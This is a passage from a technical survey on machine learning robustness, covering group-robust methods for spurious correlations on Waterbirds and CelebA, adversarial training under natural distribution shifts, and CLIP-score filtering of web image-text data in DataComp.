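Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset around a known shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either an ocean or lake or a forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear against the matching background:

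| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

(Some later papers list these counts with the bird types swapped.)

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training got 97.3% right on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training images, so waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of it, and a network that misclassified all of them could still score 98.8%. The test images split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, which gives enough examples to measure every group separately.

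Group-robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. This stops working once the network has memorised every training image, because all the losses are then close to zero. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. Group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. With early stopping it reached 88.3%.

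Group reweighting samples all four groups equally often. Group subsampling randomly removes images until every group is the same size as the smallest. Last-layer retraining trains a network normally, then replaces only its final layer with one trained on a small set of held-out images in which all groups are equally common.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the first three of these methods, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the last. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds from each paper's own experiments.

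| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 85.5 | 74.9 |
| Group reweighting | 88.0 | 87.6 | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 87.1 | – |
| Group subsampling | – | 89.1 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 92.9 |

The results for ordinary training differ by almost 22 points between papers, more than the gap between any two of the debiasing methods. Group DRO's gain over ordinary training is therefore 28 points in one paper and less than two in another. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Choosing settings this way requires group labels, even for ordinary training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over four datasets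 fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Debiasing also lowers in-domain accuracy here. It fell from 97.0% to 93.5% with group DRO and from 98.1% to 94.2% with last-layer retraining.

### A filter that uses the known shortcut

Group subsampling is a severe form of data filtering. It keeps 56 images from each of four groups, for a total of 224, which is less than 5% of the training set. In experiments by Gokhale and colleagues, AFLite kept 10% of the MNIST images, and accuracy on new domains fell by 12 points.

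Unlike AFLite, group subsampling uses labels for the background. After subsampling, half of each bird type appears on water and half on land, so the background no longer predicts the bird type. Images are chosen at random within each group, so clear and unclear pictures of birds remain in their usual proportions. Without background labels, AFLite might remove a landbird because the forest predicts its type, but it might equally remove a gull because the gull itself is easy to recognise.

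A random subset of 224 images would contain only about three waterbirds on land. The rare images seem to matter most, since *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) found that removing examples from the other groups hardly changed worst-group accuracy.

Subsampling is less suitable when the shortcut affects only a few examples. In MultiNLI, negation predicts contradiction, but only 7% of hypotheses contain one of the negation words that Idrissi and colleagues counted. Balancing the six groups to remove this shortcut discards about 96% of the pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.9% with subsampling, barely above the 67.6% with ordinary training, and 78.0% with group DRO.

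### Why 224 images can be enough

One reason subsampling helps is that large networks can memorise training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network able to fit every training example tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. On the full Waterbirds training set, a network that classifies by the background has to memorise the 240 images where the background is misleading. If the bird's appearance were unclear in 10% of the images, a network that classifies by the bird would have to memorise about 480, so training would favour the background. Subsampling leaves 224 images. Classifying by the background would then require memorising 112 of them, compared with about 22 for classifying by the bird, so training would favour the bird.

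They proved a version of this for linear classifiers, where training favours the smallest weights $w$ that fit the data. If the shortcut is much less noisy than the true feature, then

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{true}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ is the number on which the shortcut fails, $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise that the classifier uses to memorise, and the $\gamma$s are constants. When $n_{\min}$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, the shortcut needs smaller weights. Subsampling makes $n_{\min}$ half of $n$ and removes this advantage.

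Reweighting does not change the number of examples to memorise. For logistic regression that can fit all the data, the final boundary is the same whatever the group weights, unless something like early stopping limits the fit. Consistent with this, when Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and by 1.5 for subsampling.

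Another reason a small number of images can debias a bird classifier is that the network has already learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Correcting those weights takes far fewer images than learning the features. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but similar tests on small images without pretraining usually gave the same result.

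Useful features don't always reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets by retraining a classifier on features from all layers.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

Most of these methods require someone to name the shortcut and label it in at least some images. *Just Train Twice* (2021) does not need these labels in the training set. It trains a network briefly, then repeats the examples the network got wrong in a second round of training, on the assumption that these are the examples on which the shortcut fails. Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for this method on Waterbirds, the same as for well-tuned ordinary training.

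*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) retrained the last layer on held-out images balanced only by class. This gave 92.6% on Waterbirds but 73.7% on CelebA, where Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.3% with balanced groups. Waterbirds is probably too easy a test. Its validation images already split each bird type evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

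Recent methods that don't use group labels have had conflicting results. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) finds rare groups by looking for clusters of examples, and reports worst-group accuracy comparable to or better than that of group DRO and last-layer retraining on four datasets. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses an image generator to break pictures into concepts, guesses which concepts are shortcuts, and then applies group DRO. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained network without retraining it, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%. Methods with group labels reach 90% or more, but they used a larger network.

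*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested debiasing methods on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with more than one shortcut, using fixed features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same features, which is the least encouraging result in this section. As in the language experiments by Liu and colleagues, success against one shortcut did not carry over to data with several.

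High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy on new kinds of bird either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare group in Waterbirds, and most methods lost worst-group accuracy. One method that was slightly ahead on the original data dropped by about 35%.

### Debiased models under attack

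Few researchers have attacked debiased models, and there seem to be no published attacks on the group methods for Waterbirds.

For text, the closest substitutes for adversarial attacks are fixed test sets built to defeat a known shortcut. *Less is Better* (Wu and Gui, 2022) used PAWS, a set of question pairs with similar words that Utama and colleagues had also used to test their method. Ordinary BERT got 36.1% right, a model trained with the product of experts got 56.5%, and one trained with the learned-mixin got 55.7%. Wu and Gui's own method, which compresses BERT's features to a small set without needing to know the shortcut in advance, also got 56.5%. Most of the pairs differ in meaning, so a model can score higher just by answering "different" more often. The pairs also weren't chosen to fool a particular debiased model, as an attacker's would be.

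Clark and colleagues tested LMH on question-answering passages with an added distractor sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. LMH raised the score for overlap with the right answer from 42.5 to 51.8 on these passages, but lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on unaltered ones. The researchers had designed the bias-only model around the fact that the distractors never repeat pronouns or numbers from the question. Without that adjustment, the score on altered passages was 48.3. The distractors were also the same for every model, and an attacker who knew about the debiasing could write different ones.

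There is no general reason to expect debiasing to help against attacks. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) added an artificial shortcut to CIFAR-10 and attacked the trained networks on test images that still contained it. Strengthening the shortcut during training raised accuracy under attack, by up to four times as much as it raised accuracy without an attack. A shortcut that an attacker can't easily disturb can therefore raise robust accuracy while it still predicts the label, and debiasing would remove that benefit. Adversarial training can also affect how much a network relies on shortcuts, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that the direction of the effect can differ when the perturbations are small.

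## Adversarially trained image models under natural shifts

Adversarial training makes image networks more resistant to attack, but researchers disagree about how it affects them in new settings, partly because they measure different things. Some experiments measure out-of-domain accuracy without an attack, some measure robust accuracy on shifted images, and others measure how much a network relies on shortcuts such as backgrounds. Adversarial training often increases reliance on backgrounds, yet it can raise accuracy on noisy or blurred inputs. Only part of the added resistance to attack carries over to new kinds of image.

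### How an attack can make a shortcut worth using

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, begins with a linear regression model that predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ using weights $\theta$. Core features determine $y$, apart from some noise, while spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features a weight of zero, because they add no information about $y$ once the model has the core features.

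An attacker can change the features by $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. This moves the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and the attacker picks the direction that increases the error. If the features are Gaussian, the average squared error under attack is

$$L = c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80, \quad c_2 = 1-c_1^2,$$

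where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack. A model therefore needs both accurate predictions and small weights, and the attacker's limit determines how to measure the weights. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change across all features, and $\|\theta\|_q$ is then the largest single weight. For an $\ell_2$ limit it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an $\ell_\infty$ limit it is the sum of their absolute values.

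Suppose there is one core feature, which equals $y$ exactly, and one spurious feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\epsilon$ is 1. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes no errors without an attack, and its loss under any of these attacks is 1. A model that puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature has a squared error of 0.05 without an attack. Its loss under attack depends on the type of limit:

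| Attacker's limit | Size of the weights | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| $\ell_\infty$, spurious feature three times as large | 0.67 | 0.73 |

An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker has one budget for all the features, so a model that uses both features forces the attacker to divide it. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weight gives no protection unless the spurious feature has larger values. If its values are three times as large, the model needs only a third of the weight to get the same contribution, so changing the feature by 1 does less damage.

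The model could also become more robust by shrinking the core weight without using the shortcut, but its lowest loss would then be 0.90, at a weight of 0.5. Using the shortcut still gives a lower loss in every row except the plain $\ell_\infty$ one. But in a new domain where the two features are unrelated, the shortcut model's squared error without an attack rises from 0.05 to 0.50, while a model that uses only the core feature still makes no errors.

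Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core and three spurious features. As the attacker's limit grew, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training moved more weight onto the spurious features, while $\ell_\infty$ training did so only when those features had a larger scale. With a very strong $\ell_1$ attacker, the model weights all features equally, so if six of ten features are spurious, they get 60% of the total squared weight. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which suits backgrounds better than, say, the colour of an object.

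### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues took ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet and compared them with one ordinary network per architecture. The 20 adversarially trained networks covered five $\ell_2$ limits and five $\ell_\infty$ limits for each architecture.

The most direct test was ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random image. The fall in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a network uses the background. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger fall than the ordinary network. In relative terms, an ordinary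 ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ limit lost 18.9%.

Results were similar on Waterbirds, where most training birds have a matching background. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer on each network's fixed features. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. On both datasets, the gap generally grew with the attack limit used in training.

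Two other tests added noise to part of each image. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network relies mainly on the object. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, both kinds of adversarial training reduced this reliance on the object. On Salient ImageNet, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only $\ell_2$ training did. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are a weaker cue with 1,000 classes because many classes share similar surroundings, so a small perturbation is enough to make a background indicate the wrong class. This would fit their theory, in which training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker increases reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut is hard to disturb.

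The fifth dataset was ObjectNet, for which workers photographed household objects in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks have lower accuracy on ImageNet, so Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on ObjectNet by accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. The corresponding ratio for ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur affect objects and backgrounds alike, was roughly constant. They conclude that adversarial training hurts performance on new domains only when the shift makes a shortcut unreliable.

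ObjectNet is weaker evidence for this than the pasted backgrounds. It changes viewpoints as well as backgrounds, and dividing by ImageNet accuracy is a fair correction only if ObjectNet accuracy is normally proportional to it. A less accurate ordinary network might also have a low ratio. The ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 scores 70.4% on ImageNet, so the ordinary ResNet-18 (69.8%) would be a better comparison than the ordinary ResNet-50 (75.8%).

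A shortcut that still works at test time can also raise accuracy under attack, as the CIFAR-10 experiment with an added shortcut showed. That shortcut raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Making half of the classes brighter and the other half darker had the same effect. Moayeri and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on each version of ImageNet-9 and attacked them on images of the same version. Networks that could use the background were more accurate with and without an attack, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack. High in-domain robust accuracy can therefore come partly from a shortcut that would fail elsewhere.

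### When perturbations weaken the shortcut

The theory explains why $\ell_\infty$ training might not change a network's reliance on a shortcut, but Moayeri and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why some $\ell_\infty$-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, by Wang, Pan and Wang, offers an explanation.

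They study classification with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees with it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples. Each feature has Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ around a mean of $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, and its separability,

$$m = \mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

measures how easily a classifier can tell the two values apart. Adversarial training recomputes the attack at every step, which makes it hard to analyse, so Wang, Pan and Wang simplify it to two stages. They train a linear classifier on unmodified data, use it to perturb every example once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They then test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

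As a rough calculation, suppose both features have a mean of 1 when they agree with a positive label, and the spurious one agrees with the label 70% of the time. Averaged over all positive examples, the core feature is 1 and the spurious feature is 0.4. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that subtracts 0.2 from each leaves 0.8 and 0.2, so the core feature's average goes from 2.5 times the spurious one's to 4 times. The attack removes a larger share of the weaker, spurious feature, so the second classifier will rely on that feature less.

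If the spurious feature agrees 95% of the time, its average is 0.9, and the same attack barely changes the ratio. If its mean is also twice as large, the attack lowers its average from 1.8 to 1.6 and the core feature's from 1 to 0.8. The ratio of the spurious feature's average to the core feature's then rises from 1.8 to 2, which makes the spurious feature relatively more useful to the model.

Wang, Pan and Wang's results follow this pattern. With a moderate bias, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data over a wide range of feature separabilities. With a severe bias, they improved it only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and otherwise lowered it. $\ell_2$ perturbations didn't consistently improve accuracy, because the $\ell_2$ attack mostly changes the features with the most weight, including the core feature when the classifier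 relies on it.

This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues about strong shortcuts and adds a case in which adversarial training helps. The pattern persisted when Wang, Pan and Wang recomputed the attack at every training step, but all their experiments used linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic Gaussian data. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular photo classifier.

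The form of the training also matters. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) examined a method that also trains on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the network more confident in the right answer. These perturbations shifted the network's attention to the background. The researchers' correction subtracts the network's output for the background alone. On ImageNet, it reached 41.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.90% in-domain, compared with 40.18% and 62.64% for the original method.

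In this case, weakening a shortcut was associated with better in-domain and robust accuracy, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiment a stronger shortcut raised both. The two shortcuts probably differ in how easily an attacker can disturb them. The evidence about backgrounds is somewhat indirect, because the method treats image regions with low values in an attention map as background, and a person might choose different regions.

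### Shifts close to the training data

In theory, adversarial robustness should help out-of-domain accuracy. If a shift moves every image only a short distance, and a network's predictions are stable within that distance, the network should do well on the shifted images too. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) made this argument precise with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. In the $W_\infty$ version, a distance of $r$ means that no example has to move further than $r$.

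Let $R_P$ be the average loss on a distribution $P$ and $R_n$ the average loss on $n$ training examples drawn from $P_0$. Suppose perturbations of size up to $2r$ change the loss on the training examples by at most $\tau$ on average. Then, with probability at least $1-\nu$,

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r} R_P \;\le\; R_n + \tau + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\nu)}{n}}.$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of input values, and $D$ is the largest $\ell_1$ distance between two inputs. Adversarial training lowers $\tau$, which lowers the bound for every distribution within $r$.

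The last term is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything about photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so $2d$ is 6,144, and the exponent runs into the thousands even if $r$ covers the whole range of a pixel. No realistic $n$ can compensate. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect an effect in a certain direction. Yi and colleagues also say that it doesn't apply to distant shifts such as ImageNet-R, where a cartoon differs from a photograph in most of its pixels. Moving a bird from a forest to a lake changes most pixels too, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the results on backgrounds.

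The experiments tested ResNet-34s on corrupted images. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and on ImageNet-C averaged over all five severity levels.

| Test | Ordinary | $\ell_2$ training | $\ell_\infty$ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, in-domain | 94.82 | 94.93 | 93.48 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 57.75 | 71.00 | 73.78 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 67.03 | 51.08 | 41.00 |
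| CIFAR-10-C, contrast | 36.83 | 19.49 | 16.10 |
| ImageNet, in-domain | 74.01 | 73.66 | 68.36 |
| ImageNet-C, average | 14.97 | 36.26 | 33.38 |

The gains on CIFAR-10-C are large, and the losses on fog and contrast match what Yin and colleagues found. In-domain accuracy hardly fell, whereas training at the standard limit of 8/255 usually lowers it by several points, so these networks were probably trained against weaker attacks. When Yi and colleagues increased the training limit, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C first rose and then fell as the loss of in-domain accuracy began to outweigh the gains. The best limit for corrupted images may therefore be too small to protect well against attacks.

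The ImageNet-C gain is less convincing. The 14.97% accuracy for ordinary training is about half of what Yoo and Yoon reported, and the 36% after adversarial training is close to what other papers report for ordinary networks. Moayeri and colleagues' finding also suggests the opposite effect. If accuracy on ImageNet-C stays in proportion to accuracy on ImageNet, adversarial training should slightly lower both.

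In work on text, Yi and colleagues perturbed BERT's word vectors during training. This raised the accuracy of a model trained on short film reviews from 90.06% to 91.50% on long ones, and that of a language inference model trained on telephone conversations from 81.56% to 83.59% on face-to-face conversations. The gains are small but specific to the new domains, since in-domain accuracy stayed about the same.

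The best recent evidence that adversarial robustness and accuracy under natural shifts can improve together comes from bird sounds. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that mostly feature one clearly audible bird. They then tested the networks on continuous recordings from fixed microphones at seven sites, with wind, traffic and several species singing at once. The metric was class mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every species equally. Adversarial training raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples.

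The gains varied by place. The example-based network's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on the noisiest recordings but didn't change on the dataset where ordinary training already scored 0.68. Gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.75 for two versions of the training, but seven datasets are too few to establish this. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, while the ordinary baseline used neither kind of perturbation, so some of the gain may come from the weight perturbations, which also act as a regulariser.

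Resistance to attack also improved, though not against strong attacks. The example-based network kept 56% of its performance, up from 2%, when the attack targeted its internal representation at a moderate limit. Attacks on the output at the same limit left every network with less than 1% of its performance.

### Robust accuracy on shifted images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that resist attacks on their own test set also resist them on new images, which none of the experiments above measured. They tested 706 networks, 187 of them already published. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images and on four other image sets with the same classes, and did the same for ImageNet networks. Running AutoAttack on 80 sets of images per network would have taken too long, so they used an attack that is about 32 times as fast and gives similar results.

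The table gives average accuracy in percent for five CIFAR-10 networks. The first three use adversarial training, one with the 500,000 photographs that Carmon and colleagues selected and another with the generated images from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The methods CARD-Deck and PLAT did well on a leaderboard for corrupted images.

| Network | In-domain | Shifted | Attacked, in-domain | Attacked, shifted |
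|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 |
| With extra photographs | 89.6 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 36.7 |
| With generated images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Shifts reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 18 points under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 20 points under $\ell_2$ attacks, and on ImageNet by an average of 27 points. Some of this drop occurs because networks misclassify more shifted images even without an attack. But the shifted images they classify correctly are also easier to attack. For the network trained with generated images, the attack overturned about 24% of correct classifications in-domain and about 42% on shifted images.

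Networks with higher robust accuracy in-domain usually had higher robust accuracy on shifted images, and for most shifts the relationship was nearly linear. In the table, each additional point of in-domain robust accuracy corresponds to about 0.7 points on shifted images. OODRobustBench's project page notes that this doesn't follow from the known link between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, since accuracy and robustness often move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, ordinary in-domain accuracy did not predict robust accuracy on shifted images.

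Extending the line to a network with perfect in-domain robustness gives a rough ceiling for current methods. On shifted images, robust accuracy would reach 66% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 71% with $\ell_2$ attacks and 43% for ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues expect in-domain robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to level off near 90%, which would lower the 66% ceiling to about 59%. The line fits some shifts poorly, including noise, fog and contrast, and a new kind of method might not follow it.

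The network trained with extra photographs is five points more accurate on shifted images than the one trained with TRADES alone, both with and without an attack, although the two networks also differ in architecture. Across a wider set of comparisons, Li and colleagues found that extra data raised robust accuracy on shifted images by more than the in-domain improvement predicts, and that generated images worked about as well as real ones. Augmentation also raised it, but most augmentations did so by less than predicted. Some combinations failed badly on particular shifts. One published network lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

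Robustness carries over less reliably to new kinds of attack than to new images. On CIFAR-10, resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks predicted resistance to larger $\ell_\infty$ attacks well, but it was almost unrelated to resistance to attacks that slightly bend the image. According to *Generalist++*, models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks are typically less robust to $\ell_2$ attacks than models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks directly.

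### Attacks on networks built for new domains

CARD-Deck and PLAT are more accurate on shifted images than the three adversarially trained networks in the table, but they have almost no resistance to attack. Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, found similarly little resistance in methods that learn from several domains to prepare for an unseen one. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy was nearly 0% on PACS, OfficeHome, a set of rotated digits and a collection of photographs from several sources, and at most 10% on ColoredMNIST, where colour is a shortcut for the label.

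Zou and Liu's results show that a network can generalise well to new domains without being robust to attacks. They don't show that preparing for new domains reduces robustness, because networks trained in the ordinary way also have almost no accuracy under a strong attack.

Adversarial training seems to give lower accuracy on new domains than a good method designed for them. The most robust network in the table is 7.5 points less accurate than CARD-Deck on shifted images without an attack. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, also reports a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shifts within the same architecture. It found that pretraining on more data, or without labels, substantially improved robustness to natural shifts.

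Xin, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined the two kinds of training in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used perturbations specific to each training domain to remove features that vary between domains. This improved accuracy on new domains, both when a shortcut no longer predicted the label and when the images looked different from the training images.

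Li and colleagues tested a combination that trains against several kinds of attack and treats each kind as a separate domain. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 43.3% in-domain and 26.2% on shifted images, lower than the 49.4% and 30.2% for plain adversarial training with the same architecture. Its accuracy without an attack was also about five points lower on both sets of images. Li and colleagues suggest that future methods use different groups of data, rather than different attacks, as the domains.

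## Filtering web data for image-text and language models

Filters for web data try to remove garbled pages, spam and captions that don't fit their images, whereas AFLite aims to remove easy examples. Many of these filters keep the examples that an existing model scores highest, as Carmon and colleagues' filter did. This kind of filtering has made image-text models more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. But its advantage shrinks as training gets longer, and some language models have done best with no filter.

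### Scoring captions with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. It is trained by contrastive learning, which makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions in the same batch. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

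A trained CLIP model can also judge whether a new caption fits its image. If $u$ is the embedding of the image and $v$ that of the caption, the CLIP score is their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A beach photograph would get a higher image-text match score with the caption "waves on a sandy beach" than with "IMG_2041". LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, excludes pairs that scored below about 0.28, a threshold that removes roughly 90% of a web crawl.

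Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing such filters. They collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed near-copies of the test images. Participants change only the data, while the training code and compute stay fixed. Each model sees as many pairs in training as the unfiltered pool contains, counting repeats, so a model trained on a filtered tenth of the pool sees each pair about ten times.

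The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for pools of 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. "Shifted" is the average over six variants of ImageNet, including sketches, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Filter | Share kept | ImageNet, 1.28bn | Shifted, 1.28bn | ImageNet, 12.8bn | Shifted, 12.8bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.9 | 37.8 | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| LAION's rules | 10% | 55.3 | 45.3 | 75.5 | 63.7 |
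| Caption names an ImageNet class | 25% | 56.1 | 46.5 | – | – |
| Image resembles ImageNet | 23% | 57.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 30% | 57.8 | 47.4 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| Resembles ImageNet and top 30% | 11% | 63.1 | 50.8 | 79.2 | 67.9 |

Every filter raised accuracy on both ImageNet and its shifted variants. When Gadre and colleagues trained on random subsets of the pool, larger subsets always gave better results. Filtering by CLIP score worked best when it kept about 30% of the pool. CLIP-score filtering therefore beat both the full pool and a random subset of the same size. AFLite clearly beat both corresponding baselines only on HANS.

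The combined filter in the last row gave the best dataset, with 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it was 3.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP model with the same architecture and compute. But the filter chooses images by comparing them with ImageNet's training set, so it partly selects data to suit this test. At the largest scale, LAION's rules did slightly better than the combined filter on finding the right caption for an image.

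### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on sketches too, so higher accuracy on sketches doesn't necessarily mean that a model copes better with the shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use a measure that allows for this, called effective robustness. It starts with a curve $\beta$ fitted to many ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

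$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

For example, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. A typical classifier with 75% on ImageNet would get about 63% there. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so one with 75% on ImageNet would get about 69% and have an effective robustness of about 6 points. CLIP trained on web images, so ImageNet isn't strictly in-domain for it and serves here only as a reference test.

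Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. So the size of CLIP's training set, 400 million images, can't by itself explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues tested whether the captions explain it. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

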